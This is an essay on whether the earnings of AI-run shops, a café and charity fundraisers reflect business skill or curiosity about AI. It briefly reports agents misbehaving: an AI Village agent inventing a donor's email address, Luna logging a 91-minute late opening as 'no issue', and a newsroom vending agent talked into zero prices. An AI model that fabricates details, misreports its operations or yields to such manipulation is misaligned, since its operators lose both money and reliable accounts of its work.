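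Even so, the newsroom trial helps us interpret Anthropic's own results. That year, Anthropic was using the same model and the same AI chief executive in its offices, where losing weeks had become rare. A similar system soon gave away its stock in a newsroom full of people determined to break it. The controls also differed. At Anthropic a human checked every purchase, while the newsroom's second version could place orders of up to $80 by itself. But much of the damage came from setting prices to zero, which a check on purchases would not have stopped. The customers' behaviour probably explains a large part of the difference in results.

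### Could a human have done much better?

In June 2026, Andon Labs' other co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told a Fortune conference that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This was an informed opinion about a product his own company had built. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the remark without profit figures or any mention of a human-run machine for comparison, and neither of Anthropic's reports describes such a machine.

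IntuitionLabs reports a human result of $844 on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' computer simulation of a vending business, well below the thousands of dollars that the best models earned. But the buyers were simulated, so we can't infer from this result what a human would have earned selling to Anthropic's staff.

Petersson may nevertheless be right, because the job leaves little room for a skilled manager to stand out. Backlund said in 2025 that any adult could run a vending machine, and Andon Labs now considers the task "too easy" for new models, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. In an office with free drinks and a fixed number of employees, even an excellent human would soon reach the limit of what people wanted to buy, so matching a human there is a much smaller achievement than matching one in an open market.

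Lichtenberg also described the premise as a business with "no human input", but Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of difficult situations with customers. That support may have declined by June, but a fair comparison would have to give a human operator the same help or deduct its cost from the AI's earnings.

The office setting made the business easier. Anthropic provided the space, and the part of the instructions it published mentions no rent, whereas the simulation charges a daily fee for the location. Customers walked past every day and were already on Slack, so Claudius did not need to advertise. In the first phase Claudius paid for physical labour, but it could ask Andon Labs' staff questions for free. Stern's restocking at the Journal was a favour from the customer. No other shop in the building offered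 to find unusual goods on request, though employees could always buy them online.

Other conditions held the business back. No shopkeeper could undercut the free fridge. The machine had room for only about ten products per slot, and the agent could not move it to a busier street. Many customers also knew a lot about how language models fail.

Some buyers behaved like ordinary dissatisfied shoppers. CBS News reported that one Anthropic employee complained on Slack about spending $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish sweets. An office worker who wants sweets immediately may pay a high price at any nearby machine, so a good margin in an office can reflect convenience as well as the AI's skill or the novelty of buying from it.

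### What the improvement can tell us

Anthropic's two phases offer a better comparison than Petersson's remark. The first model and the later ones sold to similar customers in similar offices, under the same AI label. If curiosity added the same amount to profit in both phases, it would not affect the difference between them. The change from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks is therefore reasonable evidence that the later system ran the shop better, though neither phase shows what it would earn from the general public.

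We can't credit the whole improvement to the new models. Anthropic changed the tools, instructions and product range during the same months, and it acknowledged that the phases weren't clearly separated. Some of the most useful changes were simple, such as showing Claudius what each item had cost. The original model might also have avoided many of its losses on metal cubes if it had been shown their cost.

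The effect of curiosity also changed over time. Anthropic said it helped that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That lowered d in the formula, which would have raised profit even if the agent had learned nothing. Any drop in profitable playful purchases would have reduced profit. The new sites in New York and London complicate this further, because the shop was still new to staff there.

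Anthropic's chart of profit over time combines all of these locations. Sales per employee at the original San Francisco machine, with snacks and special orders counted separately, would show more clearly whether people kept buying once they were used to the AI.

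## What happened when AI-run shops opened to the public?

The office vending machines sold mostly to AI companies' own staff. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two public businesses, Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm. Most of their customers probably had no tie to the developers, so sales driven by curiosity are a bigger concern here than sales to related parties. Both businesses were still losing money months later.

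### Andon Market's first five months

Andon Market's lease cost $7,500 a month, and Luna had a debit card to spend its $100,000. Luna, which at first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors to prepare the premises, chose the stock and hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting, gives these details and dates the opening to 10 April. Luna told KTVU that it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

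The first reports of the shop's finances disagree. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says Luna had spent about $13,000. Spending is different from a loss because a new shop that buys shelves and candles, for example, still owns them.

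Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. This figure makes more sense as gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods) than as sales. The rent alone comes to about $250 a day. The shop's home page listed 56 opening hours a week, so keeping one assistant on duty at $23 an hour adds about $184 a day. If the $500 were sales, only $66 would be left for the goods and everything else. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would have to sell almost $870 worth a day just to cover the rent and the assistant's wages.

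Actual sales were far below either level. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), in the German trade publication etailment, reported revenue of about $20,000 after roughly five months. That is around $130 a day, less than the price of five of the shop's $28 mugs. Just over $60,000 of the starting budget remained.

A single total can't show whether sales rose or fell over those months. On the thirteenth day Luna wrote that revenue was growing, but gave no figures. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, from that month, describes few customers and two employees who did not seem to be doing anything. A Slashdot headline in September said the shop had no customers, but that may be because it had never been busy, rather than because curious visitors had stopped coming.

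### Which costs came out of the $100,000?

A fall of $40,000 looks modest for five months on an expensive street, and the balance almost certainly leaves out some costs. If Luna added the $20,000 of sales revenue to the balance, it spent about $60,000. If the revenue went elsewhere, it spent only $40,000. The estimates below use the rent, hourly wage, opening hours and AI bill that etailment reported.

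| Five months of trading | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 |
| One assistant during opening hours | $28,000 |
| AI model | $20,000 |
| Total before stock and decorating | $85,500 |
| Sales | $20,000 |

Rent and wages together come to about $66,000, more than Luna can have spent in total, and Luna also had to buy stock and pay decorators. Someone else, presumably Andon Labs, must have paid part of the rent or the wages.

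The wages are more likely to be missing from the balance. Andon Labs legally employs the assistants, and bzh.life reported that Andon Labs staff sort out the assistants' pay when Luna cancels a shift. Rent, stock and decorating could account for the $60,000 without any wages. The AI bill probably isn't in the balance either, since etailment describes it as money that Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic. These are inferences from rounded numbers, and the wage estimate depends on a rota that Andon Labs has not published. But closing for a whole week would have saved less than $1,300 in wages, so a few missed days don't change the result.

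With all these costs included, the shop lost about $65,000 before paying for any stock. The AI model cost $20,000, which was as much as the shop took in sales and would have employed a third assistant full-time for the five months. In Suleyman's test the agent has only its $100,000, so leaving wages and model costs out of the balance would make it look closer to passing than it is.

Curiosity about Luna may also earn money that doesn't appear in the shop's sales, because the publicity could bring new clients to Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up, and admitted that his own article was helping with that.

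### A shop that invited curiosity

Luna answered sceptics in its thirteenth-day post, under the heading "The Novelty Effect": "The novelty brings people in once. Quality and experience have to bring them back." By then Luna had launched a book club, which gives people a reason to return, and had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment, paying the artist only after a piece sells. A neighbour might want a San Francisco potter's vase no matter who runs the shop.

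Much else in the shop drew attention to its manager. Luna described the shop on Andon Market's home page as the creation of something that had never held a book or smelled a candle. It sold a "Luna Series" of its own art prints, along with shirts, tote bags and mugs that carried the shop's logo. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which quotes NBC News, mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* among the books. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* reports that Luna also stocked tungsten cubes. The joke about them began with the vending machine at Anthropic.

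Paying was also part of the experience. A customer picked up an old corded telephone and told Luna what they were buying, and Luna entered the sale on an iPad with a card reader. The call was not technically necessary, because a shop assistant a few steps away could have used the iPad. The shop also had no price tags, so customers had to phone Luna to learn what anything cost.

Customers had to phone the manager to find out that a bar of soap cost $10. For a curious visitor, the call may have been the best part of the trip. It was also a chance to haggle, as the San Francisco resident whom Axios met in the shop tried to do. But some passers-by who just want soap will put it back rather than call.

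This makes the label effect hard to isolate at Andon Market. An experimenter who wanted to know what Luna would earn as an ordinary seller would have to take down the sign, remove the telephone and add price tags. The last two changes might raise sales even among customers who already knew about the AI.

Luna's prices may also have separated the two kinds of customer. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. A reader who just wanted the book could save $23 by buying it elsewhere. Someone who paid $48 may have wanted a souvenir from an AI-run shop, or may not have known the usual price. An employee said many of the other products came mainly from Amazon, so neighbours could often have ordered the same things themselves.

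### Publicity without many sales

Andon Market got more free publicity than nearly all new boutiques, including a front-page New York Times story in April and coverage by USA Today, NBC News and the local television station KRON4. It still sold only about $20,000 of goods in five months.

It had been much easier to make money from attention with the memecoins. Someone who read about Truth Terminal could buy GOAT within minutes from anywhere in the world and hope to resell it at a profit. Luna's customers had to get to Union Street, where they could look around, talk to the AI, drink the free coffee and leave. Visits like these can fill a shop without adding much to its sales. The iter.ca visitor came away with a free sticker.

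Local people may not have realized that the shop was unusual, or even that it was open. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes empty front windows and no signs on the facade. The welcome sign announcing an AI-run store may have been indoors, or Luna may have added it at another time.

Luna also failed to keep the shop open reliably. Scheduling mistakes closed it for several days in the spring. One shop assistant arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the door locked for hours. Luna took months to act because it had lost track of its attendance policy. In July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). By then Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable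 5.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner. His remark is some evidence of a negative operator effect, because a locked door keeps out curious and ordinary customers alike. The remark also goes against his company's interest, so it is more credible than his praise for the vending machine.

### Andon Café in Stockholm

A café is in some ways a better place to look for ordinary demand, because people buy coffee every day and could plausibly buy the same cup at another café. Andon Café's baristas also served customers in the usual way, so nobody had to speak to the AI to get a drink.

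The AI manager, Mona, began on Google's Gemini model with a budget of a little over $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. The café opened in mid-April. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, that under $5,000 of the budget remained, and that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

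PYMNTS reported on the opening weeks of Andon Labs' AI-run café under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. According to the same article, Andon Labs said the café was not a commercial venture. The company wanted to find out how AI agents fail before anyone lets them work without oversight.

It is unclear how many customers knew about Mona. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said in an interview quoted by Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* that baristas work there, "so you don't see that it's AI when you're here" (translated from Swedish). A columnist wrote in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that the shop looks like any other coffee shop from the outside.

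Inside, however, screens showed the café's revenue in real time, and customers could pick up a telephone to question Mona. B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report that cites the news agency AFP, says the café drew dozens of people a day who were curious to see what dealing with a digital manager was like.

Even Mona's mistakes became an attraction. It had ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs, describes a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases to customers. The bad orders may have recovered some of their cost by amusing people who then bought a coffee, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary café.

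These accounts can all be true. Hanna Petersson was describing what the café looked like, not what its customers had heard about it. A commuter could order a cappuccino without looking at the screens, while another customer could cross the city to use the telephone. Reporters who want a story about an AI manager tend to interview customers who came out of curiosity, so their articles probably overstate the share of such customers.

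Kajsa Norin, a customer in the Republic World report, liked seeing the experiment push a boundary and said the drink was good. If the experiment drew her in, her first purchase was novelty demand. Later purchases would be closer to ordinary demand if she came back for the coffee and would have gone back to any café that served it.

### The café's sales after the opening

Yaniv Pohoryles's August article for the Israeli news site Ynet, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), covers Mona's first months, when it ran on Gemini. Revenue was about $9,000 and spending about $38,000. The original budget and the revenue add up to only about $30,000, so Andon Labs either put in more money or paid some of the bills directly. As with Andon Market, the agent's remaining balance is a poor guide to what the business cost. After those months, Andon Labs moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

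By November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, Mona's token costs (what an AI company charges for the text its model processes) matched or exceeded the revenue, which left nothing for the baristas, the rent or the coffee beans.

Sales had almost certainly fallen, unless the early total included a few large company orders that made the opening weeks look busier than they were. Even if the $5,700 in the May report covers the longest possible period, from mid-April to the end of May, sales averaged at least $120 a day. To match that with nine purchases, each customer would have to spend about $14, which is a lot in a café that by November sold almost no food.

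### Fading novelty or an empty display case?

The decline fits Luna's prediction that novelty brings people in once, but Mona had also stopped selling most of the food café customers expect. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI*, a secondhand Vietnamese account of a November visit, says that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some had gone to waste. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature.

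Rubel Ali, a barista who had worked there since April, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Some told him they would never come back. These people wanted an ordinary lunch, and the café lost their business for a reason unrelated to their interest in AI. The evidence for fading novelty is less direct, because nobody seems to have asked customers why they came or stopped coming.

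Fading novelty could still have started the trouble. In a hypothetical example, the café has 60 visitors a day in May, half of them curious about the AI, and sells 20 pastries a day. By July the curious visitors have gone, but Mona still orders 20 pastries, sells ten and throws ten away. Instead of cutting the order to a sensible ten or twelve, Mona stops ordering pastries, and the lunch customers leave as well. Mona would have mistaken the early crowd for normal demand, then driven away the ordinary customers by overreacting when sales fell.

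But Mona had been buying far too much since the café's first week, so the unsold pastries in the summer may have come from over-ordering and don't prove that fewer people were coming in.

Sales could also have fallen because of the season and because the café was no longer new. A café with outdoor seats probably does less business in a Stockholm November than in May. New cafés also attract neighbours who try them once, whoever is in charge, so those early sales count as ordinary demand, and losing them later doesn't mean that interest in the AI has faded. Comparing the café's sales with those of a human-run café that opened nearby in the same month would help to show how much of the decline came from these two causes.

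Andon Labs changed Mona's model during the series, just as it changed Luna's. Sales seem to have fallen after the switch, but it would be hasty to attribute that to the newer model, as it would have been if sales had risen, particularly since Mona may have stopped ordering pastries before or after the switch.

The San Francisco figures show more firmly that Andon Market was not viable as Luna ran it, because this conclusion doesn't depend on a trend. Even if all of the $20,000 came from ordinary demand, it would have covered only a little over half the rent. A human manager might also have lost money at that address, so the figures don't show how much of the loss was Luna's fault. But a person with the same premises and budget could at least have avoided the AI bill and put prices on the goods.

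Even without a human-run comparison, the café's daily sales records could help show whether purchases fell because of fading interest or Mona's ordering. Mona's orders should show when the pastries stopped. If purchases had already halved by then, the missing food can't explain that part of the fall, and fading interest becomes more likely. If purchases held steady until the display case was empty and then soon dropped, Mona's ordering is the better explanation.

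## Why do people give money to AI fundraisers?

A curious visitor to Andon Market or Andon Café could buy a mug or a coffee. We can compare the price with what other shops charge for the same item to estimate how much of the payment an ordinary seller could have earned. We can't do this for a donation, because the donor chooses the amount and receives no product whose quality could explain it. A $50 donation made out of concern about malaria therefore looks the same in the accounts as one made out of fondness for a chatbot.

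Even a donor who cares about the cause may choose a fundraiser only because it is an AI. Suppose a woman gives $50 to a malaria charity every spring, and this year she does it through an AI's fundraising page because the idea amuses her. The AI can report that it raised $50, but the charity is no better off than in other years.

### The AI Village fundraisers

The organization AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal while anyone can watch online. On 2 April 2025, four agents began their first task, choosing a charity and raising as much money as they could for it. The agents were initially two Claude models from Anthropic and two models from OpenAI, but AI Digest replaced all except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models during the task.

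The agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A to children, and raised $1,481 for it. They raised another $503 for the Malaria Consortium on a second page, which they opened for European supporters who could not donate to the first. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* says the run lasted 30 days, at about two hours a day, while AI Digest's page about the goal gives 38 days. Weekends may explain the difference, since 38 days from 2 April include 28 weekdays.

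Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account with hundreds of followers, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money. Its most popular tweets were a parody about mosquito executives panicking over malaria prevention. Another agent tried Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot. Viewers could write to the agents in a group chat. Some were helpful, and one pointed out that an agent had invented a donor's email address. Others got the agents to play Wordle or plan a trip to Warsaw.

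AI Digest set the same task again on 2 April 2026. The village had grown by then, so in *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), AI Digest instructed most of the agents not to take part, to make the run comparable with the first. Four seem to have taken part from the start (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two more joined in the last days. They raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders. In AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, however, the agents told readers that a team of 12 was working on the fundraiser.

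The newer agents produced much more material, including a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, on sites built for agents, so much of it never reached people. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one of these sites, a blogging platform called ClawPrint. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers.

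For the first twelve days the agents were also trying to beat the wrong record, because they had mistaken the $232 shown on one of the 2025 donation pages for the whole 2025 total. They had raised about $300 and were celebrating when AI Digest corrected them on 14 April. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro then asked readers to help reach the real target. The mistake probably made little difference to donations, because they came in at $20 to $25 a day both before and after the correction.

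| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 days | 23 days |
| Agents | Four at a time | Four, later six |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Could viewers write in the agents' chat? | Yes | No |

The donor numbers for 2025 come from *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. It listed 17 supporters for one charity and nine for the other, so anyone who gave to both is counted twice.

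### Why did the second run raise less?

More capable agents raised about a quarter as much money. Tekofsky, who writes about the village for AI Digest, thinks the main reason is that viewers, the main source of donations in 2025, were less excited to follow along. She attributes the drop in excitement partly to the closed chat and partly to the spread of AI agents at work, which left the novelty of an AI-run fundraiser "a bit diminished". She is well placed to judge, but she does not cite a survey of donors.

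The shorter run explains some of the fall. At the 2025 rate of $52 a day, 23 days would have brought in about $1,200, but the agents raised less than half of that. Working hours are harder to compare. The first run had about 60 hours, or 240 if we add up the time of four agents. AI Digest lists 93 "agent hours" for the second run, which is more time than the first run had if it counts the hours the run lasted, but much less if it adds up each agent's time.

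Smaller gifts mattered at least as much as the loss of donors. If the 17 donors in 2026 had given $76 each, the total would have been about $1,300. Weaker enthusiasm could have made people give less, but with so few donors, one or two gifts can change the average a lot. For example, if one donor had given $500 in 2025, the others would have given about $59 on average.

The choice of charity may also have affected donations. Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium are favourites of effective altruists, some of whom followed the village. In 2026 AI Digest recommended a widely known charity. Doctors Without Borders has far more supporters among the general public, but the agents hardly reached that audience.

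A researcher could answer some of these questions from public records. AI Digest keeps a replay of the agents' work, including the 2025 chat, and the donation sites publish totals and some donors' names and comments. The researcher could look for large single gifts, match donors' names with usernames in the chat, and check whether donations followed a popular tweet or a conversation with a viewer. At least one viewer, a user called Number72, offered money in the chat, proposing to give the malaria appeal 1 SOL, the cryptocurrency in which Lobstar Wilde's petitioner had asked for help. The records don't show how many people were watching in each year, which only AI Digest would know, or whether the same viewers would have given more to a different charity.

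### What donors wrote

*AI Village Turns 1*, the 2026 donation page, lists six donors, five of whom left comments. All five addressed the agents or mentioned the experiment, but only two also praised the charity or the cause. One wrote "You guys are precious!!" and another "Anything that thinks is my brother." A third gave the agents a poem. The fourth called Doctors Without Borders an excellent charity and the agents trailblazers of a great experiment. The fifth comment, on a joint gift from a man and his own copy of Claude, was "Good research, good cause."

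These comments suggest that people gave out of sympathy for the agents, support for the research, and concern for the charity's patients, often for more than one of these reasons. Amusement is less evident in the comments but is a plausible motive, given how well the mosquito parody did. Large donors can also want to support research, as Andreessen described his $50,000 to Truth Terminal as a research grant.

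Five comments are limited evidence of why people donated. People who comment on a marathon runner's fundraising page also tend to encourage the runner without mentioning the disease. Friends and colleagues give because of who is asking, and many would not have given to a stranger's run. The AI Village donors may likewise have given because of their relationship with a group of AIs.

At least two of the donors had some earlier connection with the agents. One had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another, who donated together with his Claude, said his Claude had talked with the village's agents during an earlier project. It is unclear how many of the others were regular viewers, strangers or people close to AI Digest. If AI Digest staff or their friends donated, their donations would be related-party revenue.

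The 2025 appeals differed in how openly they relied on the AI label. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* advertises a "first-of-its-kind AI-led fundraising initiative". The text of JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* never mentions AI, and a reader who didn't recognize the name Claude Sonnet might have assumed it was a person's. The Helen Keller page raised almost three times as much, but it opened earlier, and most donors to either page probably came from the village and knew an AI had written it.

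### Does an AI label make people give more?

Experiments on charitable giving mostly find that people give less when they know AI was involved. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues sent participants fundraising letters written by AI or by people, including some AI letters edited by people and some human letters edited by AI. Both kinds raised donations by similar amounts when participants did not know how the letters were produced. When the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, the increase disappeared, even if the AI had only edited a human's letter. The letters themselves stayed the same, so this is close to a pure label effect.

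An earlier experiment shows why it matters whether people believe the label. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Some saw it labeled "Jessie" and others "Jessie (bot)". About a third of each group thought they were talking to a human, so the label hardly changed what people believed. Among those who believed the label they saw, the odds of donating were about 40% lower for "Jessie (bot)" than for "Jessie". However, people who believed a label may have differed in other ways from those who doubted it, which weakens the comparison.

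An AI can raise more money than professional fundraisers when donors aren't told it is an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people received a £1 bonus and chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, without being told which. They could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the professionals gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. In the terms used for the shops, the difference between the AI and the professionals is an operator effect of almost 15 pence with the label held fixed. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

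Claude Opus 4.6 also created the 2026 donation page, so its poor result in the village is hard to blame on an inability to ask for money. The researchers supplied a paid participant who was ready to chat for ten minutes in the experiment, whereas the village's agents had to find their own donors.

This difference also helps reconcile the experiments with the donors' comments. The money a fundraiser receives is the number of people who see the appeal, times the share who give, times the average gift. An experiment holds the number of people constant, so it measures only how the label affects people who are already reading. In the village, many people were there because of the label. In an invented example, 100 people read an ordinary appeal and 5% of them give $30, which makes $150. An AI label attracts 2,000 people to another appeal but lowers the share who give $30 to 1%, so that appeal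 makes $600, four times as much. If the next AI appeal attracts only 300 people and 1% again give $30, it will raise $90, less than the ordinary one.

### HustleGPT: investors instead of donors

People have also put money into a business because an AI was directing it. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and had $100 to turn into as much money as possible. He promised to do whatever it said, except manual labour, and reported each step on Twitter. GPT-4 suggested setting up a website, Green Gadget Guru, that would earn commission on eco-friendly products. Fall spent about $77 on a domain name, hosting and advertisements on the first day.

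Fall's audience grew much faster than his business. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he went from fewer than 4,000 followers to more than 96,000 within weeks. After four days, he claimed to have raised about $7,800 from investors, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* puts the amount at up to $7,700 and describes it as "donations and investment", so some of the money may have been gifts.

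Revenue was $130, or about $1 for every $60 of outside money. The Hustle attributes it to the green gadgets website, but Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* says Fall had earned nothing except through the Twitter thread. He was also charging $5 to join a chat group, which had 1,501 members by 19 March. If they had all paid, the fees would have come to about $7,500, so either most members joined without paying or Fall did not count the fees as revenue.

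An investor, unlike a donor, may hope for a return, and a business with tens of thousands of followers has some value whoever runs it. Investors could reasonably have expected Fall to sell advertising to that audience. But the followers came for the story of an AI in charge, and Fall, not the AI, decided to tell it in public. On the second day, a Twitter user objected that the thread "was not HustleGPTs idea" and seemed to be the main source of income, and said this made the experiment meaningless.

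On 12 April Fall announced that he would prioritize his other work over the project, and many followers accused him of grifting. The website still had only one blog post, and the rest was placeholder text.

Most people who raise money for AI-related projects can't expect a reception like Fall's. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared AI projects with others before and after the rule, and estimated that disclosure reduced the money raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The drop was larger for projects that relied more on AI. In follow-up experiments, people who read about heavier AI use thought the creator was less competent and were less willing to pledge money.

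## Is attracting attention itself an economic skill?

Many founders would pay for an audience the size of HustleGPT's, so why should anyone subtract novelty demand from an agent's earnings? The case against subtracting it runs as follows:

1. We judge businesses by what they earn, whatever their customers' reasons for paying.
2. Winning attention is part of running a business.
3. Some AI agents won attention, and people paid them because of it.
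4. So the money these agents received shows economic competence.

### Testing the premises

We judge businesses by their earnings, up to a point. A shopkeeper can spend a souvenir hunter's money like anyone else's, but a person buying the shop will ask where the money came from. If an ice cream kiosk takes in $30,000 in August, the buyer won't assume that it takes in $360,000 a year. An earning test also uses past sales as a guide to what the agent could do later or elsewhere, so it matters why the customers bought.

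Some people who run AI ventures also don't treat all income as equal. The writer Nat Eliason built an agent called Felix with the agent software OpenClaw and gave it the goal of making a million dollars. In Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), he said that if a venture makes money only by pumping a coin, "it's not a business".

This standard may rule out a good part of Felix's income. OpenClaw Report put the agent's revenue in early March 2026 at about $195,000, with almost $95,000 of it in the cryptocurrency ether. At about the same time, a host on the podcast read out a figure of almost $80,000 for Felix's products. Other people had launched a Felix token and directed its fees to Eliason, so much of the ether may have come from trading the token.

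Winning attention is part of business. Sherwood News justified interviewing Luna, Andon Market's AI manager, by saying that real shop owners have to talk to the media. But attention helps a business only if it brings in more than it costs. Luna said that the shop's tungsten cube had prompted emails, calls and Google reviews, while tea and chocolate sold in larger numbers. The shop bought each cube for $162 and charged $225, so it earned $63 per cube sold, and enquiries alone earned it nothing.

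Felix once advised against buying attention. When Eliason proposed a publicity stunt in which Felix would run a vending machine, Felix replied that the machine could cost up to $10,000 and that the money would be better spent on its existing businesses, which had better margins. This was sensible commercial advice, but it is only one decision, and the account comes from the agent's owner.

The weakest premise is that the agents won the attention themselves. Eliason had built an online following with advice on productivity, and his posts about his agent drew hundreds of thousands of views before it was called Felix. Felix had several exceptional days of sales when he discussed it on another podcast. According to OpenClaw Report, Eliason still reviewed Felix's original posts on X and let it act alone only in replies.

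Andon Market's attention also came largely from other people's efforts and from the appeal of AI in general. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) noted that the only customers in another reporter's account of the shop were a couple from Sydney. They had used AI to plan their holiday and intended to ride in a driverless Waymo taxi the same day, so Luna's choice of candles probably had little to do with their visit.

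### Given, created and exploited fame

An agent's fame can come from other people or from circumstances, such as a well-known developer or press interest in the first venture of its kind. We call this given fame. Created fame comes from the agent's own work, such as jokes that strangers share. Exploiting fame, which means turning an audience into money, is a separate skill, wherever the audience came from. Truth Terminal had created fame from its posts and given fame from Marc Andreessen's interest in it.

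Suppose a famous AI laboratory gives an agent a van and lets it sell the right to name the van for a year. Newspapers cover the launch, and a software company offers $10,000 before the agent has done anything. The agent invites rival companies to bid and sells the name for $16,000. The first $10,000 came from fame the agent was given, and the other $6,000 came from its skill in exploiting that fame.

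The agent then writes a travel diary that attracts many readers. A year later, interest in the launch has faded, and the same auction brings in $30,000, compared with the $5,000 it would have brought in without the diary. The extra $25,000 came from fame the agent created, so it is much better evidence of skill than the first offer was.

Demand for the diary could still be novelty demand. If readers would have ignored the same diary by a human driver, the agent relied partly on the AI label to attract its audience. Skill and novelty can therefore contribute to the same payment, so we can't assume that all income from novelty demand is unearned.

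Alex Tew, a British student, showed in 2005 how much a person can earn by attracting attention and selling it. His Million Dollar Homepage was a grid of a million pixels, which he sold as advertising space for $1 each. It raised $1,037,100, according to Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2017). Tew auctioned the last 1,000 pixels for $38,100, about 38 times the usual price, so he was also good at exploiting the attention. Indie Hackers reported that the sale took 138 days. An agent that did the same would have a good claim to have passed Mustafa Suleyman's test, even though it hadn't designed a product or dealt with a manufacturer.

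Tew showed some skill even though his buyers were paying for a novelty. He had the idea first and had to attract his own audience. But his success was weak evidence that he could run an ordinary business, and he later said it had taught him to look for "ideas that would get attention instead of provide value".

Defenders of the AI ventures can answer that human founders benefit from fame too. A pop star who launches a perfume starts with millions of potential customers, and her sales to fans count as revenue. But when we judge how good she is at business, we allow for her fame by asking what another founder would have achieved with the same name on the bottle.

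Suppose a retired footballer opens a restaurant and every table is full for three months. He created his own fame, but he did it by playing football, so the full tables are no evidence that he can run a kitchen. If his manager persuades those diners to come back for the food, the repeat bookings are some evidence of the manager's skill. A chef who became famous for her cooking would be a different case, because her fame is evidence of a skill the restaurant needs.

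Luna is closer to the footballer's manager, since other people supplied most of the fame and Luna's job was to use it. The shop's poor sales despite front-page coverage suggest that Luna did this badly. Axios quoted the shop as saying "We're not pushing sales," which may partly explain the result. But Luna's instructions were to make a profit, and a more capable shopkeeper could have made more of that much publicity.

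### Does the premium last?

Even an agent that wins attention by its own efforts may do so in a way that few others can repeat. The thousandth AI-run shop won't make the front page of the New York Times. If curious people spent a total of $1 million a year at AI-run shops, however many there were, ten shops would average $100,000 each, but a thousand would average only $1,000. The first shop's accounts would then be a poor guide to what the thousandth could earn.

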